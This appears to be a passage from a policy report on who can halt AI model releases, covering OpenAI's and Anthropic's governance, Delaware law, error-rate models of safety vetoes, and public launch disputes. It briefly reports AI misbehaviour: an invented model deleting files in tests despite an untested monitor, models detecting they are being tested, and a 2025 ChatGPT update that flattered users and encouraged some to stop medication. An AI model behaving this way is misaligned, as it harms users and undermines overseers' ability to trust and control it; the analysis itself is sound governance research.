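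*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kolter was still chair in November 2026. The foundation had added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board that September. Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, so he and Kolter are the two outside directors that Delaware required. OpenAI must also give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

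The most unusual condition requires directors of the commercial company to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". A director deciding whether to delay an unsafe model would therefore have to ignore the head of sales's estimate of lost revenue. But somebody first has to classify the problem as a safety issue. If managers present it as a quality issue, directors can consider the lost revenue. The rule covers directors' decisions, but under the *Preparedness Framework* the chief executive makes the initial decision to release.

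Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements and calls the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also serve on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also owns 26% of the company, so its wealth rises with successful launches. California's remedy is annual training for directors who sit on both boards, which the commercial company's compliance chief helps to provide. Training may clear up confusion about directors' duties, but it will do little to reduce the temptation of profit.

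### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave outsiders the power to choose directors through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of shares that carry no right to profits, and its trustees own no stock in the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had become a trustee. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

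The trust's shares at first let it elect a few directors, then gradually more, and it can now choose four of the seven. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 securities filing that the trust can elect and remove these directors but generally has no vote on other stockholder matters. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who opposed a launch would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time.

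Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) nevertheless describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. It clearly can in one case. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a Risk Report and the resulting release plans are adequate. But Sharma points out that the board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Commercial managers argue much the same when they say that a rival has already launched, so the trust can reject that argument if executives admit they are relying on it.

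The trust also had a right to advance notice of some actions before the company went public. These included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Notice would have given the trust time to act through its directors. However, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three directors chosen by the trust had opposed a launch and the other three had supported it, Amodei could have made the decision himself.

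Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the trust's terms were public, raised the concern that stockholders could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule it if the employees, who have their own special shares, vote with them. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

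Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*, which KSL published. The committee helps oversee model safety, but its role in a disputed release is less clear than that of OpenAI's. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer and AI policy specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule that decisions about disputed releases must go to the board.

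| | OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All directors of the commercial company | Four of seven |
| Power over releases | The committee can halt any release on safety grounds | Must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals' risks |
| Financial stake | 26% of the company | None |
| Who can enforce the terms | California's attorney general, in a San Francisco court | Trustees, the company, the founders' joint vehicle and some large investors |

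An outside investor who wants to sue to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement needs at least 10% of the relevant votes, alone or in a group. Sharma notes that the investor must have held them for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's valuation, that stake is probably worth roughly $100 billion or more.

### Companies with a controlling shareholder

In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's shares with those of companies where one person has most of the votes. Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each is also his company's chief executive. The directors can formally stop a launch, but the chief executive can replace them, so giving the board the last word comes close to giving it to him.

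Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but neither is chief executive. They could support the directors against management, but they could also side with management, and Brin has worked on Google's AI models himself.

### Whether the law would make a board stop a release

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, and judges rarely second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal interest in the outcome. A board can therefore delay a profitable launch, or approve a risky one, without much fear of losing a lawsuit.

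A public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests gives its directors still more freedom. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that, in Gadinis's view, Twitter's directors would have broken their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors may give up sales for safety.

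Under Delaware law, outsiders cannot enforce a company's public benefit purpose against its directors. A hospital, for example, could not sue them on that basis after a hacker used a model to break into its systems. Stockholders can sue over the balancing duty if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. They would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or struck a balance no sensible person would approve.

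Directors also have a duty to monitor the company. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court held that they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company is obeying the law. For years, shareholders who sued on this ground almost never won.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* made such claims more credible in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because contamination was about the most important risk a company that made only ice cream could face. In 2021 a lower Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders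 alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not demand regular safety reports. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

In both rulings, the judges decided only that the shareholders' cases could proceed. The rulings still give the board of a frontier developer a good reason to create a safety committee, read test results and record what it did about them, but they don't require the board to reach the right answer. If Blue Bell's directors had received a report on listeria every month, discussed it seriously and misjudged the danger, they would probably have met this duty.

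Directors have a stricter legal duty when they know the company is about to break the law. If a developer's published framework forbids a release, going ahead would breach California's SB 53, and directors who knowingly allow it may be liable for permitting an illegal act. They would have to stop the launch or get management to make it comply.

OpenAI's rule about considering only the mission doesn't guarantee a refusal either. The rule prevents a director from considering revenue, but the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. She could sincerely believe that an early release would do that, for instance by helping hospitals find security holes.

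### What directors know, and when they know it

Boards of large companies typically meet fewer than ten times a year. OpenAI released three models within a month in 2026, so its full board could not have debated each one at an ordinary meeting. A small committee can meet by phone at short notice, but it still needs to know there is something to discuss. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the launch. A director who received it that afternoon, along with the company's other test results, would have had little time to find out what was missing.

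Much of what directors know comes from the people they supervise. Company leaders brief OpenAI's committee on test results, and Kolter's right to see everything the commercial board receives is of limited use if managers have left out the bad news. OpenAI has said the committee also regularly meets representatives of its safety and security teams. That helps if those employees feel free to contradict their managers and can call the chair between meetings.

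A board has less technical expertise than the company's staff. Of the four people OpenAI named to the committee in 2024, only Kolter was a machine learning researcher. The others knew about security, law and running a company, which helps more with questioning an executive than with judging whether a model detected that it was being tested.

### The dismissal of November 2023

Directors who do learn of a problem may still have to back down. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

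The directors had formal authority over the chief executive but not enough real authority to keep him out. A board can't run a company whose staff have left, and OpenAI's employees could find new jobs almost immediately. The directors had also given them only a vague explanation for his sudden dismissal.

An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, although directors' complaints included a disputed account of safety approvals for GPT-4. The board was not trying to stop a launch, and employees would find a three-week delay to a model much easier to accept than the loss of a popular chief executive. Many researchers might welcome the extra time. The episode is therefore strong evidence that dismissal is a hard power to use, but weaker evidence about a committee that can halt one release without removing anyone.

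But the power to halt a release depends partly on the power to dismiss the chief executive. If she ignores the committee, the board must be willing to remove her or go to court, and an executive who remembers 2023 may doubt that it would do either.

### Should an outsider have the final power?

Directors answer to a company that gains from launches, so some people want someone outside the company to have the last word. Developers have so far given outsiders access but not control.

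OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help catch what its own staff overlook. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and its raw written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, except where it stated otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

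The embedded assessors that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit in September 2026 should see more. They can't stop a release, but they could solve much of the board's information problem if they reported directly to its safety committee. Directors would hear about a failed test from people whose pay and promotion didn't depend on the chief executive, as long as the company couldn't end the arrangement if it disliked the findings.

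Governments can go further, as when the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

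Officials had no launch date or sales target to meet, and they may have known about threats that OpenAI did not. But a request of this kind gives them wide discretion. If they refuse a customer without publishing a standard, the customer can't tell whether the reason was security or politics, and has nowhere to appeal. OpenAI could also have declined the request, at least formally, though a company that needs the government's goodwill would hesitate to do so.

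The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would turn requests into a legal requirement. Developers would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

A board that delays a model may lose customers to a less careful rival, and no company's board can solve that problem alone. Mandatory approval would help because a regulator can hold every developer in its jurisdiction to the same rule, though it could not hold back foreign developers in the same way. The regulator would also need staff who understood the models as well as the companies do, and the law would have to specify what happens when the regulator misses a deadline.

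Outside approval is also limited by timing, because a regulator that approves public releases becomes involved only after employees have used the model. Even with the MONITOR Act in force, directors would have to watch training and staff use themselves. The case for an outside decision on the launch itself, like the case for a safety veto, is much stronger for severe dangers than for ordinary faults, because reviewing ordinary faults would have officials spend time on models that endanger nobody.

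### The board decides on 1 October

Suppose the invented developer's board has a safety committee with the same power as OpenAI's. None of its three members works for the company, and it next meets on 14 October.

On 25 September the chief executive decides to launch on 1 October with the new monitor, which nobody has tried on this model. She informs the directors in one sentence of her weekly note, mentioning a late test result and "additional safeguards". The note is accurate, and none of the directors replies.

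The safety reviewers have the right to contact the committee's chair, and one calls her on Saturday morning. The chair asks for the transcripts. An outside assessor who works at the company reads them over the weekend and tells her that the model deleted files in two tests and that the monitor might not have stopped it.

The committee meets by telephone on Monday, 28 September. The chief executive says a two-week delay would put $96 million of sales at risk. OpenAI's terms would require the directors to disregard that figure, while Anthropic's directors could weigh it against the danger. One director thinks the committee is interfering in a matter it barely understands. The other two vote to halt the release until the reviewers have tested the monitor on long tasks.

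The chief executive is angry but complies. The research lead already wanted three more weeks, so the staff are unlikely to revolt. The founders, who hold most of the votes, are less pleased, and two of the committee's members are due for re-election in the spring.

If the reviewer had not been allowed to call the chair, the committee would have first discussed the deleted files on 14 October, when customers had been using the model for almost two weeks.

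## How an override changes the number of wrong decisions

Whoever decides on a release can make a bad release, by putting out a model whose residual risk is too high, or cause a needless delay, by holding back a model whose risk is acceptable. If managers can override a safety refusal, the company will usually have more bad releases and fewer needless delays. The override is worth having only if the delays it avoids would have done more harm than the bad releases it adds.

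### When everyone must agree and when one approval is enough

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two kinds of organisation whose reviewers make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, because every reviewer would have to misjudge them, but it also rejects more good ones, because a single mistaken refusal stops a project.

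*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the theory to committees that require any given number of approvals. A committee should require more approvals when more of the projects it considers are bad, or when a bad project loses more relative to what a good one earns. By that reasoning, a developer could let one product manager approve a small update but require several people to agree on a model that might be dangerous.

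*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested the theory on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. As the theory predicts, funds whose managers all had to agree bought fewer bad stocks and missed more good ones than funds where any manager could buy alone. Csaszar estimated that reducing either error by about the difference between the two structures would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%. But individual funds varied widely, and structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either error. Neither kind of fund did better overall, because each lost on one error what it gained on the other, and missing a dollar of profit is as bad for an investor as losing a dollar. For an AI developer, one error can do far more harm than the other, so the choice of structure matters much more.

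### A hundred invented models

Suppose the invented developer's safety reviewers and commercial managers both assess the same 100 candidate models, 10 of which are unacceptable. The reviewers approve 90% of the acceptable models and 20% of the unacceptable ones. The managers approve 95% and 60%, respectively. A mistake by one group doesn't make the same mistake by the other more or less likely. These figures are invented, and any fractional numbers of models below are averages over many batches of 100.

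| Safety reviewers | Commercial managers | Acceptable models | Unacceptable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 76.95 | 1.2 |
| Approve | Refuse | 4.05 | 0.8 |
| Refuse | Approve | 8.55 | 4.8 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.45 | 3.2 |

If both groups must approve, the company makes 1.2 bad releases and holds back 13.05 acceptable models. If the commercial managers can override the reviewers, the managers' judgement alone decides, and the company makes 6 bad releases and holds back 4.5 acceptable models. If either group can release a model without the other, the company makes 6.8 bad releases and holds back 0.45 acceptable models.

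Compared with joint approval, the override changes the outcome only for models that the reviewers refuse and the commercial managers approve. It releases 8.55 more acceptable models and 4.8 more unacceptable ones. It is therefore better only if releasing an unacceptable model does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as needlessly delaying an acceptable one (8.55 ÷ 4.8).

The commercial managers would be right in 64% of these disputes. A head of sales could truthfully tell the board that most of the models he had pushed through were fine, even if the override was doing more harm than good. The board would also need to know how much harm the other 36% had done.

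If a four-week delay costs $192 million, as in the earlier calculation for a company with OpenAI's revenue, the break-even cost of a bad release is about $342 million, averaged over unacceptable models that cause an accident and those that don't. If the accident would do $1 billion of damage, the override saves money only if an unacceptable model has less than a 34% chance of causing it. For an accident that would do $200 billion of damage, the chance must be below about 0.17%.

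A safety team would hardly ever launch a model that the sales team didn't want, so the rule that either group may release is unlikely inside one company. It better describes an industry in which several developers can each release the same dangerous capability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several agents can act alone, the action happens more often than is best, even if all of them want only the common good. If five developers each wrongly approved such a release 20% of the time, and their errors were independent, at least one would release it 67% of the time.

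### Do the people who override know better?

An override would be easier to defend if managers used it mainly when they knew something the reviewers didn't. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied a similar question at 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could ignore the rating. When managers chose from similar groups of applicants, the people they hired left sooner if the managers appeared to overrule the test more often. The paper concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

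Some of the apparent overrides may not have been real, since the researchers couldn't see job offers and a manager may have hired a yellow applicant only after the green ones had declined. The hiring test was also unusually good evidence, because its designers had compared applicants' answers with their later performance at work. Nobody can check a test for catastrophic misuse in this way, because there is no long record of catastrophes to compare it with. A manager who distrusts a safety test may therefore have better reasons than one who distrusts a hiring test, but he still has to show that his own judgement is more reliable.

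### Changing the assumptions

The break-even point moves a lot when the invented figures change. Each pair of numbers in this table gives bad releases first and needless delays second.

| Assumption | Both must approve | Commercial override | Override pays if a bad release costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.2 and 13.05 | 6 and 4.5 | 1.8 delays |
| The two groups' errors overlap completely | 2 and 9 | 6 and 4.5 | 1.1 delays |
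| Stricter reviewers, who approve 80% of acceptable models and 5% of unacceptable ones | 0.3 and 21.6 | 6 and 4.5 | 3 delays |
| More accurate reviewers, who approve 95% and 5% | 0.3 and 8.8 | 6 and 4.5 | 0.75 delays |
| Only one model in 100 is unacceptable | 0.12 and 14.4 | 0.6 and 4.95 | 20 delays |

Reviewers and commercial managers make some of the same errors when they rely on the same test report. In the extreme case in the table, the managers approve every model the reviewers approve, so they catch none of the bad models the reviewers miss. Joint approval then lets through 2 bad models instead of 1.2. The case for an override is also weaker, because nearly half of the disputed models are unacceptable.

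Adding reviewers does little to correct errors they share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculated that twelve reviewers with very similar training, whose biases have a correlation of 0.9, remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent reviewers would. Averaging their judgments gives a steadier result, which may make them more confident, but that result is almost as biased as a single reviewer's judgment. A company that gives several people a veto gets more protection if they have different training and run different tests.

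Stricter reviewers let fewer bad models through, but they also refuse many more good ones, which makes overriding them easier to justify. More accurate reviewers are harder to justify overriding. Someone who wants to protect a safety veto from commercial managers should therefore usually ask for better tests before tougher pass marks.

If unacceptable models are rare, an override will nearly always seem to have been right. With one unacceptable model in 100, about 95% of overrides release an acceptable model. A company that overrode its reviewers twice a year would take about ten years, on average, to release an unacceptable one, and perhaps longer before anyone got hurt. But if an unacceptable model could do thousands of times as much harm as a delay, overriding would still be a mistake, because it does more harm than good once that ratio exceeds about 20.

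### Trying again until the model passes

Commercial managers don't need an override if they can keep resubmitting a refused model. In the example, the reviewers have a 20% chance of approving an unacceptable model. If their errors are independent from one review to the next and nobody changes the model, the chance that it passes at least once is 48.8% in three attempts (1 − 0.8³) and 89% in ten. The company could say that its safety reviewers had approved every release, though some of those approvals would have come only after several refusals.

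Real reviews aren't fully independent. Arbuzov distinguishes bias, which a reviewer brings to every judgement, from noise, which varies by chance from one judgement to the next. Resubmitting a model can change the result only through noise, so it doesn't help if the reviewers always catch a particular fault. For a group of models that pass 20% of the time on average, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is therefore between 20% and 48.8%.

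Noise can be considerable even among experts. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The experiment shows how much a second opinion can depend on who gives it, although choosing papers for a conference with limited places differs from checking a model against a safety requirement.

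Repeated review can also improve decisions if the company counts every result. Suppose three independent safety teams review each model, at least two must approve it, and the commercial managers must still agree. The company would then make 0.6 bad releases and hold back 6.9 acceptable models, both fewer than with one safety review. If only one of the three teams had to approve, it would make 2.9 bad releases and hold back 4.6 acceptable models. Even that lax rule is better than an override, which holds back about as many acceptable models but allows 6 bad releases.

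The drawback is that three reviews take more work than one. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) makes this point about decision structures between unanimity and a single approval, which balance errors better by consulting more people. The three reviews needn't take three times as long, because the teams can work at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz noted that hierarchies lose the most time when each reviewer waits for the previous one to finish.

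### What reviewers do when they expect an override

Sah and Stiglitz treated each person's error rate as fixed, but a reviewer whose findings are repeatedly overruled may search less carefully. Aghion and Tirole explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997).

In one theory of authority, a boss and a subordinate each decide how much effort to put into finding out which project is best. The boss has the formal right to choose. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she learns nothing, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. He then has real authority, although she could still overrule him.

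The subordinate's reward for extra effort is proportional to (1 − *E*)*b*, where *E* is the chance that the boss is well informed and *b* is the subordinate's gain when his preferred project goes ahead. If *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, this reward halves. A boss who studies everything herself therefore keeps control, but her subordinates take less initiative.

An advisory safety team can have a lot of influence over a chief executive who lacks the time to read the test results. Aghion and Tirole found that a boss is more likely to accept a recommendation without much checking when the decision is urgent, which gives more influence to whoever writes the recommendation in the last week before a launch. This helps the reviewers less if a head of sales is deciding, because an uninformed boss defers only to someone whose aims are reasonably close to her own.

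The theory fits safety review imperfectly, because it describes subordinates who propose projects, whereas reviewers mostly try to stop them. Supervision also doesn't always discourage effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their theory with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct and closer checking makes people behave better. A chief executive who checks that reviewers ran the required tests may make them more careful. But if she regularly replaces their judgement with her own, they have less reason to look for faults that the required tests don't cover.

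*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested the theory in a laboratory game played for money. Effort generally changed in the predicted directions, but players without the final decision made even less effort than predicted. Between 30% and 50% of them, depending on the version of the game, made none, although a little effort would almost always have been worthwhile. Safety reviewers have stronger reasons to keep working than players in a game, including professional pride and fear of a disaster, so the effect on them may be smaller.

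A modest loss of reviewer effort would still matter in the invented example. If the commercial managers override only half of the refusals they disagree with, the company makes 3.6 bad releases and holds back 8.8 acceptable models. If the discouraged reviewers then start to miss 40% of unacceptable models instead of 20%, bad releases rise to 4.2 with no further reduction in delays. The override is then worthwhile only if a bad release does less than 1.4 times as much harm as a delay, down from 1.8 times.

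Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can limit the damage by becoming known for overruling people only in matters important to her. This might work for small updates. But the launches most important to a chief executive are those with the most revenue at stake, and these may involve the most capable models. Reviewers who expect to be overruled on those launches would have the least reason to search hard for faults in the models.

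### Overrides that nobody records

A reviewer who expects to be overruled may write "some concerns remain" instead of refusing a release. If the safety team gave way like this in every dispute with the commercial managers, the company would make the same 6 bad releases as with an open override, but its records would show no overrides. Aghion and Tirole warn that any count of how often a boss overrules people must allow for this self-censorship. Requiring executives to sign for each override doesn't solve the problem, because no override occurs when the reviewer has already given way.

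Reviewers may also share less information. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, when a boss and a subordinate have different enough aims, the subordinate does better by withholding early information that the boss could use to overrule him. A reviewer who expects the head of sales to dispute a preliminary finding may wait to report it until she is certain, which leaves less time to repair the model.

A veto prevents fewer bad releases if the commercial managers leave all the checking to the reviewers. If the managers approve 80% of unacceptable models instead of 60%, bad releases under joint approval rise from 1.2 to 1.6, still far fewer than the 6 under an override.

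The calculations also treat every model as either acceptable or unacceptable and every decision as yes or no. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) describes a more realistic version, in which the chance of approval rises smoothly with a project's quality. A model slightly over the risk limit may be much more likely to be approved than a very dangerous one, so a count of bad releases can exaggerate the harm. Companies can also repair a refused model or release it to fewer people, which makes a refusal less damaging than cancelling the launch.

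No developer has published real figures for the error rates invented here, and measuring them would be difficult. A company that assessed ten models a year, one of them unacceptable, would need decades to tell whether its reviewers caught 80% of unacceptable models or only 60%. It could learn faster by secretly giving reviewers models with known faults.

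## What happened at AI companies when launch plans met objections

Only about ten disputes over AI launches have become public, nearly all of them at OpenAI. Outsiders can learn from them how some objections ended and, less often, who made the decision, but the cases are too few and too concentrated at one company for anyone to work out a developer's real error rates.

Some of the evidence is sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now controls a rival developer, xAI. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution, but honest ones can be mistaken or know only what a colleague told them. Companies' statements are on the record, but companies choose what to leave out. Newspapers also rely on anonymous employees, who may describe arguments that the company would rather keep private, but readers can't tell how much those employees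 saw or whether they had a grudge.

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. After three weeks the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about OpenAI's mission and structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether any witness was right about a particular launch.

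### Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested a version of it in India through its Bing search engine. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, set up to review such releases, had not reviewed this one. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, described the episode under oath, as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted people to follow safety procedures reliably by the time models became more powerful.

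Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. In June 2024 it acknowledged to *The New York Times* that it had used an early version without the safety board's prior review, and said the board had approved the test later. Sworn testimony and the company's own admission make this one of the best-documented cases. It is also unusual because someone at Microsoft, whose name is not public, went ahead without asking the reviewers rather than overruling an objection.

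OpenAI's directors didn't hear about the test from their chief executive either, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. Her insiders also said that at a meeting in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This account is less certain than that of the Indian test because it depends on insiders' descriptions of a conversation.

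Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the board could not trust the information it received enough to make informed decisions. TechCrunch also reported that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, which would have left directors unable to object beforehand, whatever their formal authority.

### The argument over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable version of GPT-4, at its developer conference on 6 November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and made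 sure the safety board reviewed the model (AI Directory, *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*).

Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, had made what appears to be the same accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, and he connected it with GPT-4 Turbo. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he said that the screenshots supporting this accusation had all come from Murati and that he had never discussed the matter with Kwon, so his memo doesn't independently confirm the accusation. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

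The accusation therefore depends mainly on Murati. She was directly involved and testified under oath, but she now runs a competing AI company and had fallen out with Altman, who she said had "undermined" her (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Musk's lawyers used her evidence, along with Sutskever's and Toner's, to attack Altman's honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

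If she is right, a chief executive tried to avoid a safety review and failed because a colleague was senior enough to question what he had told her and careful enough to call or write to a lawyer. A junior engineer might have taken the chief executive's word for it.

### GPT-4o launches on time

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Anonymous members of the safety team told the paper they had felt pressure to finish before the launch date, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." They also said OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

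OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, thought a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the schedule had been squeezed. People on both sides therefore accept that the testing period was short but disagree about whether it was long enough.

No reviewer is known to have refused to approve GPT-4o. The launch date limited how much evidence they could collect, and they approved the model on that evidence, so nobody had to override them. It isn't publicly known who insisted on 13 May, but *The Wall Street Journal* later reported, citing people familiar with the launch, that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. In August OpenAI published its assessment of the model, which rated the overall risk "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release.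 That result is reassuring about GPT-4o, but a company that gives every model only a week of testing will eventually miss a fault that takes longer to find.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT far too agreeable. The chatbot praised terrible business plans and encouraged some users who said they had stopped taking their medicine. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

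OpenAI then published an unusually frank account of its decision. The new version had done well in formal tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it relied on the good results and launched despite the testers' unease. It has since called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such problems even when the numbers look good.

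*The New York Times* reported in November 2025, relying partly on anonymous employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had found one version too flattering. But that version had done better than rival versions on a measure of how likely people were to return each day, which matters a great deal to a company that sells subscriptions.

Companies rarely invent their own mistakes, so OpenAI's account is good evidence of what happened, but it doesn't identify who made the decision. The testers' objection was advisory, and OpenAI has never suggested that they could have stopped the update. Measuring daily use was not simply greed, since people also return to products that help them. But the measure could not show whether users came back because ChatGPT was useful or because it flattered them.

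### The "code red" of December 2025

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's new Gemini 3 model did well. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had asked to delay the release so they could improve the model, but executives went ahead.

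The newspaper's report relies on unnamed sources. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, publicly denied that the model came out that week because of the code red, saying that work on the model had been going on for months. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can plan a release for months and still refuse a request for more time at the end.

Going by the report, the employees wanted a better model and had not found a danger. The executives therefore overruled an objection about quality. That is much easier to defend than overruling one about safety, because users disappointed by GPT-5.2 could go back to an older model or switch to Gemini.

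### OpenAI postpones its open-weight model

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In June Altman moved the release from early summer to later in the summer because the research team had found something promising and wanted more time. On 11 July, with the launch due the following week, he postponed it again for further safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it.

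OpenAI's researchers trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking before releasing the model on 5 August. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level. OpenAI published the method and the result, so outsiders can see how the company used some of the time it had.

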